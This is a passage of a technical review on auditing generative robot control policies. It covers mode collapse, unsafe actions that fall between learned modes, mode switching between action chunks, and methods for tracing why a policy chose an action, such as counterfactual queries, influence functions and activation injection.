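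The drop in success is clearest for Rotate QR Code. Zhang and colleagues attribute it mainly to the recovered mode, which succeeded only 40% of the time, but that rate comes from just five attempts, two of them successful. A third mode, which the standard policies had used in only three of 45 rollouts, now appeared in 12. Five of those rollouts failed, out of 12 failures overall. The policies succeeded less often largely because they now attempted two behaviors they performed badly. In Place Shoe, the recovered mode did better, succeeding in six of seven attempts.

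Matching may have its own drawback, because it changes the noise paired with each observation even though it leaves the noise distribution of the whole batch unchanged. If the data for an observation contain only one kind of action, the network trains mostly on noise from one region for that observation, but has to handle noise from everywhere when the robot runs.

The results also depend on when noise matching starts. When Zhang and colleagues matched noise from the start of Push-T training, average coverage fell to 90.3%. When they waited until epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the data) instead of epoch 50, the favored direction took 77.3% of rollouts instead of 65%. Standard policies concentrate on fewer modes as training continues, so a mode count from an early checkpoint can be very inaccurate for a later one.

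Another remedy is to collect different data. Chew Chia and colleagues stop at random points in a demonstration and ask the demonstrator for several actions from exactly the same state, a method they call vine sampling. This is practical with a motion planner or in a simulator that can reset. On their simulated truck-unloading task, vine sampling took about 30 times as much computation as ordinary data collection to produce a dataset of the same size.

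### Whether success depends on having several modes

Pan and colleagues found little sign that collapsed policies perform badly. They compared flow matching with regression on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network designs for both, and regression did about as well on most. Flow matching led by more than 5% on only a handful, mostly tasks that need high precision, and these were not the tasks researchers usually consider multimodal.

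They also looked for modes directly. At states chosen for their ambiguity, such as the symmetry axis of the Push-T block, the sampled actions formed a single cluster. They then ran each policy in three ways: with all initial noise set to zero, with ordinary random noise, and with the average of the actions from 64 noise vectors. Averaging two distant modes should produce a bad action, as it does in the obstacle example. But success changed little:

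| Task | Zero noise | Random noise | Average of 64 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Tool Hang | 78% | 80% | 76% |

An auditor can run this test using only repeated queries to the policy. A large drop in success would show that the policy often chooses between distant actions. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the policy may face such a choice at only a few moments in a rollout. Averaging may also do little harm at those moments if it leaves the robot slightly to one side, since the policy may then favor that side at the next observation.

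In another test, Pan and colleagues removed multimodality from the data. They ran a trained flow policy with zero noise, kept its successful rollouts as new demonstrations, and trained new policies on them. Flow matching had succeeded 78% of the time and regression 58% with the original human demonstrations, compared with 72% and 64% with the new ones. Flow matching's advantage therefore fell from 20 points to 8 when there was no multimodality to learn. Multimodality could explain part of that 12-point drop, although the new demonstrations may also have been easier to imitate in other ways.

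Pan and colleagues instead attribute the advantage to refining an action in several steps, with noise added during training. To test this, they built a policy that samples nothing at run time. Its first pass predicts an action from a blank input, and its second pass, trained on noisy actions, corrects that prediction. On a group of long simulated tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow matching and 78% for regression.

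These results undermine the usual argument that robots need generative models because demonstrators disagree. Like Chew Chia and colleagues, Pan and colleagues suspect that the data are too sparse to show the disagreement. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues estimate in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) that several standard datasets contain barely more than one mode per observation. Pan and colleagues leave open how much multimodality matters for policies trained on many tasks.

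### When a missing mode matters

A policy that loses one of two modes performs much better than one that averages them. Datres and colleagues tested this on a physical surgical robot, using a tissue-grasping task that could be done in two valid ways. A regression policy averaged the two and never succeeded, while a generative policy that had collapsed to one of them succeeded 85% of the time.

Less variety in the demonstrations can make a policy more successful. *Geometric Entropy* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the shapes of demonstrated paths varied. Success rose with variety at first, then fell once the demonstrations became ambiguous about which strategy to follow. For a pretrained VLA, extra variety essentially only reduced success.

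Collapse can also make a robot safer, if the surviving mode is the safer one. A policy that always passes an obstacle on the side away from people is easier to test and predict than one that sometimes passes close to them. But in Push-T the training seed determined which mode survived. If the same happened with the obstacle, retraining on the same data could make the robot pass on the other side without changing its success rate. An auditor who relies on a policy always passing on one side has to measure this again for every new checkpoint.

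A policy that has kept only one mode can fail when that mode becomes infeasible, for example because a box blocks the usual route or a joint reaches its limit. Datres and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can reach the same point with its joints in several arrangements. A policy that has learned only one arrangement can fail even though the demonstrations contained another that would work. Similarly, when a planner calls the policy as one of its skills, the policy's only approach may turn out at run time to break a constraint.

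A verifier doesn't solve this problem, because it can only choose among the candidates it receives. In one scene from the truck-unloading task, where a robot had to pick boxes from a stack, ten draws from a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations all produced the same grasp, while ten draws from the policy trained with vine sampling produced three of the four available grasps. When a search procedure picked the best candidate, 100 draws from the ordinary policy still gave much worse results than ten from the vine-sampling policy.

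The most direct test is to block the favored route and count again. The policy may switch routes because the obstacle changes its observation. If it does, its apparent collapse on the open course matters less, but the auditor still needs to measure its success on the second route separately, because a policy may perform poorly in a mode it rarely uses. If it keeps heading for the blocked route, the auditor has found a failure that rollouts on the open course could not have revealed.

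## Finding unsafe actions that sampling itself creates

A policy can sample an unsafe action even if every demonstration was safe and the policy has learned every mode. A single draw can land between two modes and produce an action that belongs to neither. Successive draws can also come from different modes, so the robot begins one safe motion and continues with part of another. Neither problem occurs in a policy that has only one mode left, so restoring a lost mode can introduce both.

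### Why some noise leads between modes

With a deterministic sampler and a fixed observation, the policy is a function from noise to actions. In the obstacle example, this function returns −1 for some noise and +1 for other noise. Because the function is continuous, it must also return 0 for some noise, and the obstacle is at 0.

How often this happens depends on how steeply the function rises. For example, the function clip(L·u, −1, 1) multiplies a Gaussian number u by L and limits the result to the range from −1 to 1. The action lands between −0.9 and 0.9 whenever u is within 0.9/L of zero, which happens in about 7.2% of draws at L = 10 and 0.7% at L = 100.

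Datres and colleagues prove a general version for any number of modes and any number of noise entries:

L·B ≥ (N − 1) · (Δ/2) · φ(Φ⁻¹(τ))

- L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two noise vectors.
- B is the bridge mass, the probability that a draw belongs to no mode.
- N is the number of modes that the policy samples with a probability above some threshold τ.
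- Δ is the smallest distance between two modes.
- Φ⁻¹(τ) is the value that a standard Gaussian number falls below with probability τ, and φ is the Gaussian density.

The proof uses the fact that two noise vectors leading to different modes must be at least Δ/L apart, because the function cannot stretch a shorter distance to Δ. This leaves gaps between the regions of noise for different modes, and noise from the gaps leads to no mode. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on the probability that the noise falls in these gaps.

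If the modes in the clip example are the actions within 0.1 of −1 or +1, then Δ = 1.8 and N = 2. With τ = 0.4, the bound puts the bridge mass at no less than 3.5% for L = 10 and 0.35% for L = 100. The true values are about twice as large because the proof counts only half the gap.

A related bound limits how many modes a smooth function can cover at all:

N ≤ 1 + ⌊ 2(√(2π)·|Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π)·τ) · L/Δ ⌋

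The brackets mean rounding down. A policy that covers many separated modes therefore needs a steep function, and some draws will fall between the modes unless the function is extremely steep.

The number of sampling steps affects the steepness. With the ideal denoiser from the obstacle example and five equal steps, the function's slope at zero is about 33, and 3.6% of draws end between −0.9 and 0.9. With ten steps, the slope is about 4,500 and the share falls to 0.026%. Trained networks are often less sensitive to noise than the ideal denoiser, so an auditor has to measure the share instead of calculating it.

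### In-between actions in experiments

Datres and colleagues tested the tradeoff on four simulated navigation tasks. The policy received one image and produced a complete path of 60 points, which it could not correct afterward. For each task, they drew 4,096 noise vectors and picked 100 pairs that led to different modes. For each pair, they then generated a path from each of 101 points on the straight line between the two vectors.

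The table shows the results for a flow-matching policy. "Steepness" is the largest measured stretch divided by the distance between modes.

| Task | Valid modes | Steepness | Invalid paths between modes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | almost none | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | almost none | 99% |
| Radial | 16 | 2.6 | 46% | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.7 | 55% | 41% |

More than half of the policy's paths were invalid, even though it covered all 16 modes in Radial and 15 of 16 in Corridor. Judged only by the number of modes it covered, the policy would have seemed nearly perfect.

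Smoothness may not explain most of those failures. With τ = 1% and the measured steepness, the bound requires a bridge mass of only about 8% in Radial and 11% in Corridor. The true minimum could be even lower, because the measurements may have missed the steepest jump. Ordinary imprecision could also cause failures, since the sixteen routes are closely spaced.

In the tissue-grasping task on the physical surgical robot, the robot could safely grasp the tissue on either side of a sensitive region, which stood for something like a tumor, but an action between the two would grasp the region itself. All 90 demonstrations avoided the region, with 45 on each side. The regression policy, which averages the two sides, grasped the sensitive region in all 20 of its trials. A flow-matching policy used both sides equally often and succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, but grasped the sensitive region in the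 other. One failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

A policy that had collapsed to one side also grasped the forbidden region twice in 20 trials, so entering that region does not prove that a sampled action fell between two modes the policy had learned.

An in-between chunk of actions does less harm if the robot executes only a small part of it before sampling again. *ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) tested two averaging policies on the simulated obstacle course with 24 routes. Both always failed when they executed ten actions per chunk and always succeeded when they executed two. An auditor should therefore judge an in-between chunk by the part the robot would execute.

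### Finding the observations to test

In-between actions and mode switches require an observation for which the policy has learned at least two modes. Datres and colleagues built an estimator that searches a dataset for such observations. It works in five steps:

1. Pick a recorded robot state and find similar states in other demonstrations of the same task, taking at most one from each.
2. Take the actions that followed each of these states and compress them to two numbers.
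3. Fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the states and compressed actions together.
4. Use the mixture to calculate how the actions are distributed at exactly the chosen state, so that differences between neighboring states don't count as different modes.
5. Draw 4,096 samples from that distribution, move each uphill to the nearest peak, and count the peaks that attract at least 2.5% of the samples.

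On the navigation tasks, where the right answers are 2, 4, 16 and 16, the estimator returned 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. On robot datasets, most of the averages were close to one:

| Dataset | Modes, 10 future actions | Modes, 30 future actions |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

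*ODE Policy* (2026) similarly reports that clearly distinct actions for the same observation occur in only a small part of robot tasks. Standard benchmarks therefore give policies few opportunities to sample an in-between action, so a high success rate on them is weak evidence that the policies would not do so elsewhere.

But an average near one doesn't rule out ambiguous states. An average of 1.07 could mean that 7% of states have two modes, and a robot may pass through one of those states in every rollout. Datres and colleagues suggest the ambiguity may be concentrated at the start or where routes branch. The estimate also depends on how similar the states must be. With a stricter limit, the Kitchen figure for 30 actions drops from 1.23 to exactly 1.

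Yang tried to predict from measured multimodality where policies that sample their actions would outperform one that averages them. The predictions failed on all six datasets from the robomimic benchmark and on two other tasks. An auditor can use the multimodality estimator to rank states and choose which to test, but a low average for a dataset is not a good reason to skip the test.

### Testing for in-between actions

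At each chosen observation, the auditor draws several thousand chunks with the deployed settings and labels each with its mode or with "none". The share labeled "none" estimates the bridge mass. Some of the chunks labeled "none" will be harmless, such as a slightly wider path around the obstacle, so the auditor runs them in a simulator and records how many are unsafe.

If the unsafe share is small, ordinary draws may miss it. The auditor can then look directly between the modes, as Datres and colleagues did, by taking two noise vectors that lead to different modes and moving from one to the other. A straight line has a drawback, however. Its midpoint is about 29% shorter than an ordinary noise vector, and one of the world action models discussed earlier failed when its noise was just over 5% too short. Rotating from one vector u₁ to the other u₂ avoids this:

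u(θ) = u₁·cos θ + u₂·sin θ, for θ from 0° to 90°

When the noise has many entries, every point on this path has about the length of a typical noise sample. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the auditor can rotate all the noise vectors together. The search shows what the in-between actions look like and whether any are dangerous, but not how often they occur, because the auditor chose the noise rather than sampling it.

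### Switching modes between chunks

Sampling more often limits the damage from one bad chunk, but it also gives the policy more chances to switch plans. In an example from *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), a robot is executing a chunk that passes above an obstacle when the policy samples a new chunk that passes below it. Both chunks are valid, but the new one arrives seven time steps late, when the robot is already going over the top. Jumping to the new chunk causes a violent acceleration, and averaging the two sends the robot towards the obstacle. *Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (2026) calls this failure cross-chunk mode stitching.

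If the scene stayed equally ambiguous, a policy that samples left and right with equal probability would choose the same side in four consecutive draws only one time in eight. In practice, moving left usually makes the left route more likely at the next draw, so the policy switches sides much less often.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the Mode Switch Rate on the course with 24 routes in *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies*. This rate is the share of successive chunk pairs that change route around the same obstacle, excluding pairs whose routes they could not classify. It was 4.0% for a diffusion policy with independent noise. If switches were independent, a rollout with 20 classified pairs would have a 56% chance of at least one switch.

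### Choosing a chunk that continues the last one

*Bidirectional Decoding*, which Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) introduced in the paper of that name, draws several candidate chunks and executes the one that best fits the previous choice. It measures the fit by

L_B = Σ_τ ρ^τ · ‖a_new(t+τ) − a_old(t+τ)‖

The sum covers the time steps that both chunks include, and ρ gives less weight to steps further ahead. A second score favors candidates that resemble other samples from the trained policy and differ from samples from an early, undertrained checkpoint. This score keeps the robot from following a poor plan just because it chose that plan before.

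Across seven simulated tasks, the method raised success by 32% relative to drawing a single chunk when it drew 16 new candidates after every action. On a physical robot that had to pick up a moving cup, it succeeded at least twice as often as each alternative, with 20 trials per method.

The benefit depends on whether the robot needs to sample so often. Liu and colleagues also tested VQ-BeT, a policy that chooses among discrete action codes, on Push-T. Without disturbances, executing whole chunks succeeded 64% of the time. Sampling after every action reduced this to 48.9%, and Bidirectional Decoding recovered only part of the loss, reaching 54.4%. With strong disturbances, executing whole chunks succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Bidirectional Decoding.

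The method also needs a candidate from the current mode. If the policy now gives that mode a 10% probability, there is about a 19% chance that none of the 16 candidates will come from it.

### Guiding the sampler towards the last chunk

Real-time chunking, the method that Black and colleagues propose, changes the denoising process so that a single draw continues the current motion. It treats the new chunk like a picture with a missing part. Some actions are already certain to run before the new chunk is ready, so the sampler holds them fixed and fills in the rest to match. At each step, it corrects the velocity v, which here points from the noise towards the action:

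v′ = v + g · (Y − Â)ᵀ diag(W) ∂Â/∂A

A is the current noisy chunk, Â is the clean chunk that the network predicts from it, and Y is the unexecuted part of the old chunk. g sets the strength of the correction, up to a cap. W gives a weight of 1 to actions that are certain to run, weights that fall towards 0 to later ones, and 0 to those beyond the end of the old chunk. Black and colleagues found that when they matched only the actions certain to run, the new chunk sometimes still followed a different strategy from the old one.

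Real-time chunking was tested with the VLA π0.5 on six tasks for a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle with a match. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay did not reduce the work the robot completed per unit of time. When the robot instead paused between chunks, it slowed down as the delay grew. Averaging overlapping chunks made the robot shake so much at those delays that its protective stop activated. In simulation, real-time chunking also outperformed Bidirectional Decoding, by a margin that widened with delay.

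Malhotra, Liu and Finn (2025), in *Self-Guided Action Diffusion*, use a simpler correction. At each denoising step, they move the predicted chunk to reduce its squared distance from the old one:

ℒ = Σ_i 0.5^(i−(t+h)) · ‖â_i − a_i^prior‖²

Here â_i is the predicted action at time i, a_i^prior is the old chunk's action for that time, and t+h is the first time step in the comparison. The weight halves with each later step. On Push-T, one guided draw did about as well as 16. Across several simulated tasks, guidance raised the success of single draws by an average of 71% in relative terms. It also improved the success of GR00T-N1, an earlier NVIDIA model, by 28.4% on one set of tasks and 12% on another.

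The gains on one task grew from 6.4% to 14.3% as the demonstrations became more varied, which fits the idea that guidance prevents switches. But Malhotra and colleagues had to tune the guidance strength for each setting, and too much guidance reduced success. The specification of the audited system should therefore include the guidance strength.

### Other remedies, and why smooth motion is not enough

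Wu and colleagues retrain the policy to use similar noise for successive chunks instead of correcting the actions. This lowered the Mode Switch Rate from 4.0% to 3.2% and raised success from 73.1% to 79.0%. Yang's ElevateHead chooses a mode once, at a point where the demonstrations branch, and keeps it for the rest of the episode. On a simple task with two routes, making the policy commit more often reduced switches from 1.38 to 0.35 per episode and raised success from 74.4% to 91.2%, although Yang developed the change on that same task.

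Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, compared several remedies on ten long tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with 1,300 episodes per method. SEAM, their own, pulls the new chunk towards the old one without computing gradients through the network. They measured how abruptly the motion changed by

j_t = ‖a_(t+1) − 2a_t + a_(t−1)‖

and compared its average at the boundaries between chunks with its average inside them.

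| Method | Success | Abruptness at boundaries | Abruptness inside chunks | Denoising time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 94.8% | 0.195 | 0.094 | 1.00× |
| Averaging overlapping chunks | 82.7% | 0.031 | 0.031 | 1.00× |
| Real-time chunking | 95.1% | 0.090 | 0.075 | 1.22× |
| SEAM | 95.7% | 0.141 | 0.074 | 1.01× |

Averaging produced by far the smoothest motion but the lowest success in the table, so an auditor who measured only smoothness would have preferred the worst policy. When overlapping chunks come from different modes, averaging them can replace jerky motion with an action that falls between the modes.

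The other three success rates are too close to tell apart. Datres and colleagues estimate that LIBERO averages barely more than one mode per state, so much of the abruptness there probably comes from small disagreements within a mode. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well each remedy prevents dangerous switches.

### Testing for mode switches

The auditor counts mode switches by running complete rollouts with the deployed delay and number of executed actions, and saving every raw chunk. At each boundary between chunks, they label the mode of the unexecuted part of the old chunk and of the matching part of the new one. The policy has switched if the labels differ. A monitor can also compare successive chunks during operation, but it may not be able to identify the modes.

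Some switches are justified, for example when a person steps into the chosen route. The auditor can check what caused a switch by sampling many more chunks from the observation where it happened. If nearly all of them follow the new mode, the observation caused the switch, but if they split between the old mode and the new one, the noise caused it.

The auditor then needs to know whether an unlucky switch between modes would be dangerous. In a simulator, they can start a rollout with a chunk from one mode and replace it partway through with a valid chunk from another. Repeating this at different moments shows when a switch causes a collision or exceeds the robot's acceleration limits. The same switch may be harmless far from an obstacle but leave no time to go around it when made just in front.

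Any remedy that favors the old plan also needs a test of how quickly the robot can abandon that plan, because strong guidance could make it keep following a route that is no longer safe. The auditor blocks the current route after the robot has started along it and measures how long the robot takes to change course, with the remedy on and off.

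## Tracing why a particular action was chosen

When a sampled action causes an incident, the policy could have produced it because of the scene, the instruction, the noise, particular demonstrations or something inside the network. An auditor can start with the first three, since testing them takes the least access.

### Changing the scene or the noise

A counterfactual query reruns a logged sample with one part of the input changed. Suppose a robot passed an obstacle on the side close to a person. The auditor first checks that a replay reproduces the logged action. They then erase the person from the camera images, move the obstacle or reword the instruction, and run the sampler again with the same noise, including any added during sampling.

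A single query can mislead, though. In the obstacle example, an exact deterministic sampler goes to +1 whenever the initial noise is above a threshold, which is 0 if the policy samples both sides equally. Suppose erasing the person raises the probability of +1 from 50% to 60%, which lowers the threshold to −0.25. Erasing the person then changes the outcome of one draw in ten, those that start between −0.25 and 0. A draw that starts from 0.5 ends at +1 with or without the person, so querying it alone would suggest that the person has no effect. A draw that starts from −0.1 switches sides, so querying it alone would suggest that the person fully determines the outcome.

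The auditor therefore needs many noise vectors and should use the same ones in both scenes. With 1,000 vectors, the standard error of the estimated 10-point change is 0.9 points in this example, compared with 2.2 points if each scene gets fresh noise. The reduction in error may be smaller for a real network, because the noise that leads to a mode in one scene may not lead to it in the other.

Next, the auditor keeps the original scene and redraws the noise, as in the test for what caused a mode switch. If the draws split about evenly between the two sides, nothing in the scene explains why the original action went to +1 instead of −1. The auditor can still ask why the policy gives +1 a probability of about 50% with a person standing there.

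Edited images need a control, because a policy may react to traces of the editing. Erasing an irrelevant patch of the same size shows how much of the change in the policy's behavior comes from the edit itself.

Instructions are easier to change. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave π0.5 an empty instruction while keeping the starting layout fixed. On simulated tasks that share one scene, its success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8%. On tasks that each involve picking up a different object, it fell from 91% to 31.6%. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

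Changing only the object's name made no statistically significant difference to where the arm ended up. Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to start the task but doesn't use it to determine where the arm goes. The instruction as a whole must still affect where the arm goes, because when several tasks share a scene, only the instruction specifies which one to do.

Small changes to the layout can matter more than the wording. On one long task, π0.5 failed all 25 trials with one range of consecutive simulator seeds, but succeeded in 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 with the neighboring ranges. Grant and colleagues interpret such a pattern as brittleness around one arrangement of objects rather than poor performance on the task in general.

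### Comparing the action with the training data

With access to the demonstrations, an auditor can check whether the policy simply repeated one of them. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, measure this with a similarity score:

S = 1 − d₁/d₁₂

Here d₁ is the average distance between the sampled action sequence and the closest training sequence, and d₁₂ is the distance between that training sequence and the second closest. The score is 1 for an exact repeat of the closest training sequence and 0.5 for a sequence halfway between the two training sequences.

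He and colleagues trained Diffusion Policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. They then tested it with the cup between those places. The policy closely reproduced one of the four nearest demonstrations, whereas a policy that had learned how the motion depends on the cup's position would have blended them. Even when given a picture of a cat or a dog, it produced an action sequence very close to one from its training data. With unfamiliar images, it usually produced the same one or two sequences.

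He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) conclude that Diffusion Policy works like a lookup table, finding the most similar training image and recalling the action that went with it. To test this, they built an explicit lookup table, which performed about as well as Diffusion Policy on small datasets. According to their slides, it took about 0.009 seconds per decision, compared with 2.65 for Diffusion Policy. This shows that a lookup table is good enough for these tasks, but it is weaker evidence that Diffusion Policy works like one internally, since two different methods can succeed equally often.

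Other kinds of policy behave differently. The 2026 conference version of *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* compares Diffusion Policy with two others on the same dataset: ACT, a smaller policy that generates action chunks without diffusion, and GR00T, a VLA with extensive pretraining.

| Policy | Relation to the training actions | Unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | Repeats them | Robust |
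| ACT | Interpolates between them | Brittle |
| GR00T | Interpolates between them | Robust |

The slides describe GR00T as mixing interpolation with memorization in unfamiliar scenes. The word "robust" can mislead here, because He et al. do not claim that the recalled action is the right one, and a robot that responds to a picture of a cat with a smooth grasp has not coped with the situation.

If the score is close to 1, the auditor can look up the matching demonstration and compare its scene with that of the incident. For example, the robot may have reached for a place where a cup stood in that demonstration. Human demonstrations of the same task also resemble one another, so the auditor needs a baseline for judging a high score and can get one by scoring demonstrations that the developer left out of training.

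The score also depends on how densely the demonstrations cover the task. In a large dataset, the two closest sequences may be almost identical. This makes d₁₂ tiny, so an action that differs only slightly from both gets a low or even negative score. Reporting d₁ as well avoids this problem.

He and colleagues suggest that a diffusion policy's varied behavior comes from randomness in which training sequence it recalls. The cup experiment can't test this because it was designed to use only one demonstration per position.

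### Estimating the influence of each demonstration

An action's resemblance to a demonstration doesn't prove that the demonstration caused it. The direct test is to remove the demonstration, retrain the policy and see whether the action changes, but repeating this for hundreds of demonstrations takes too much computation. Influence functions instead use a single trained network to estimate what would change.

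Suppose training gives demonstration i slightly more weight. To a first approximation, the network's parameters then move in the direction −H⁻¹∇ℓ_i, where ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of that demonstration's loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The effect on any outcome J is

I_i = −∇J · H⁻¹∇ℓ_i

A positive influence means that giving the demonstration more weight would raise J. *CUPID* (2025) defines J as the policy's expected return, a measure of how well it performs, and estimates each demonstration's influence from a set of rollouts. Developers can then rank demonstrations by influence to remove harmful ones or choose which new ones to add. An auditor could instead define J as the probability of an unsafe mode.

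Estimating ∇J from rollouts normally requires the gradient of the log-probability of each sampled action, but a diffusion policy has no simple formula for that probability. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which includes CUPID, therefore uses a substitute loss to adapt influence functions to diffusion policies.

Even an exact influence explains the probability of a behavior better than it explains a single draw. Suppose the obstacle example has 50 demonstrations on each side. Removing one from the +1 side lowers the probability of +1 from 50% to 49.5% and moves the noise threshold from 0 to 0.013. A draw that starts from a noise value of 0.5 still ends at +1. The auditor would have to remove 28 of the 50 demonstrations on the +1 side to change that result, so no single demonstration is responsible for it.

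The training seed can also hide the effect of a demonstration. In the Push-T experiments, the seed determined which way a policy turned the block. An auditor who removes a demonstration and retrains once may therefore see the direction reverse because of the seed, not the demonstration. To check an influence estimate, the auditor needs to train several policies with the demonstration and several without it.

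### Reading and replacing activations

An auditor who has the model's weights can study its activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer as the network runs. In a VLA such as π0.5, the auditor can study the vision-language model separately from the action expert, which does the denoising.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression, usually linear, that predicts some property from the activations, such as the arm's speed. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into a small number of features from a large learned set. Grant and colleagues use

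z = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = Wᵀz + b

Here h is a vector of activations, and TopK keeps the 64 largest entries of its input and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. The auditor can then see which features are active when, for example, the gripper opens, and set one of them to zero to test whether the robot's behavior changes.

Activation injection copies activations from one run into another. Grant and colleagues recorded activations while a policy did task A, then wrote them into the same policy as it faced the scene for task B. In π0.5, they replaced the activations for all 50 actions in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. At each time step, they checked whether the new action was closer in direction to the action recorded for A or the one recorded for B.

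| Model | Episodes | Followed A, near ties excluded | Followed A, near ties included | Success at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8%* | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7%* | 0% |

*Based on the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the action, with 2,907 episodes for X-VLA and 180 for GR00T.

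Replacing the activations with random ones of the same size made π0.5 fail at B but did not make it follow A more often than chance. The effect therefore depends on what the recorded activations contain.

The result for π0.5 is less surprising than it looks. Its last two layers come just before the output, so replacing all their activations fixes the velocity at every sampling step, whatever the cameras show. The sampler then adds the displacement recorded for A to whatever noise it starts from:

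â_0 = a_A + (w_new − w_A)

In simulation, Grant and colleagues got exactly the recorded action when they reused the noise that had produced it. Two draws of fresh noise gave errors of 2.18 and 3.73, although the recorded action had a length of only 1.03. Most of their simulated runs used fresh noise, so those runs also contain this error.

The measure of success is also lenient, because it compares only the directions of the actions. In a separate test with 54 episodes, π0.5 still followed A in 87% of them after Grant and colleagues shuffled A's recorded steps.

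The differences between models partly reflect differences in the experiments. SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million parameters, has an overall rate of 52.1%, which combines 78.6% for injections into its action expert with 25.6% for injections into its vision-language model. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way it interleaves the two parts. But they could replace only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA, which may also have weakened the effect. GR00T's rate ranged from 33.3% on long tasks to 85.6% on tasks that share a scene.

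### Coordinates or objects

Grant and colleagues repeated the π0.5 experiment on a physical UR10e arm, this time reusing the recorded noise. The two tasks were putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one.

| Condition | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
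| Random activations | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The eight failures with the toy came after the arm had reached for it and failed to grasp it.

They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during recording. In all 50 trials with injected activations, the arm went to the old position. It closed its gripper on nothing or, if another block was there, picked up the wrong one. Grant and colleagues conclude that the injected activations encode a motion tied to coordinates in the workspace, not a goal such as "pick up the toy", and that this helps explain why VLAs fail when objects move.

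The experiment supports the conclusion about the injected activations, but is weaker evidence about the policy's normal behavior. With the velocity fixed, the arm could not respond to the object's new position. Without injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new position. A benchmark that Grant and colleagues cite provides better evidence of brittleness. In it, moving objects cut the success rate of an unmodified π0.5 from 92–98% to 8–38%.

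A smaller edit earlier in the network is more informative because the later layers must still compute the motion from the scene. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction to the activations in an early layer of its vision-language model. They derived the direction from the difference between runs with the real instruction and runs with filler.

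π0.5 then completed the intended task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 with filler alone and 139 with the real instruction. A random direction gave 6, and a direction from another task gave 2. This is good evidence that the added direction carries the goal. Similar edits restored the goal in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. None of the tests had to overcome a competing instruction.

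Grant and colleagues also offer a rule for diagnosing failures. If the robot moves confidently to the wrong place, the fault is probably in the action expert, and if it never commits to a motion, the fault is probably in the vision-language model. They derived the rule from networks they had deliberately disrupted, so real failures with the same symptoms could have other causes. For example, a policy that recalls the wrong demonstration would also move confidently to the wrong place.

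### Steering single features

Other researchers change one property of a motion, such as its speed, while leaving the task the same. If changing a feature reliably changes the motion, that is evidence that the feature helps cause it.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) interpreted individual neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to its layer's output, scaled by the neuron's activity. They found the words each vector promotes most, then grouped neurons associated with words such as "fast" or "slow" and set their activity to a fixed value. In simulation, activating the "fast" groups in OpenVLA made the arm move 27.7% further on average than activating the "slow" groups, but the effect ranged from negligible to large. OpenVLA generates actions as tokens instead of denoising them, so the method may not work for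 policies that start from noise.

Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026), in *DiMaS*, tested policies that start from noise. A linear classifier on the activations of SmolVLA's action expert separated fast motions from slow ones almost perfectly in the later denoising steps. But shifting the activations in a fixed direction, including the direction a linear model associated with speed, did not reliably change the robot's speed under either SmolVLA or π0.5. Shifts meant to speed the robot up and shifts meant to slow it down often both made it faster or both made it slower.

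Khayatan and colleagues found that the activations for fast and slow motions have differently shaped distributions, so no single shift can turn one into the other. Their method learns how to map one distribution onto the other, then moves each activation halfway to its mapped position. It slowed the robot significantly on a set of long tasks, but the success rate fell from 96% to 90%.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for features whose activity changes at recurring moments, such as when the robot grasps or releases an object. In OpenVLA, editing individual features measurably reduced success. In π0.5, editing one feature in the vision-language model had almost no effect, while editing features in the action expert caused failure with nearly every scoring method used to choose them. If part of a network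 fails whichever features are edited, an auditor can infer little from a failure there about what any one feature means.

### What the internal evidence establishes

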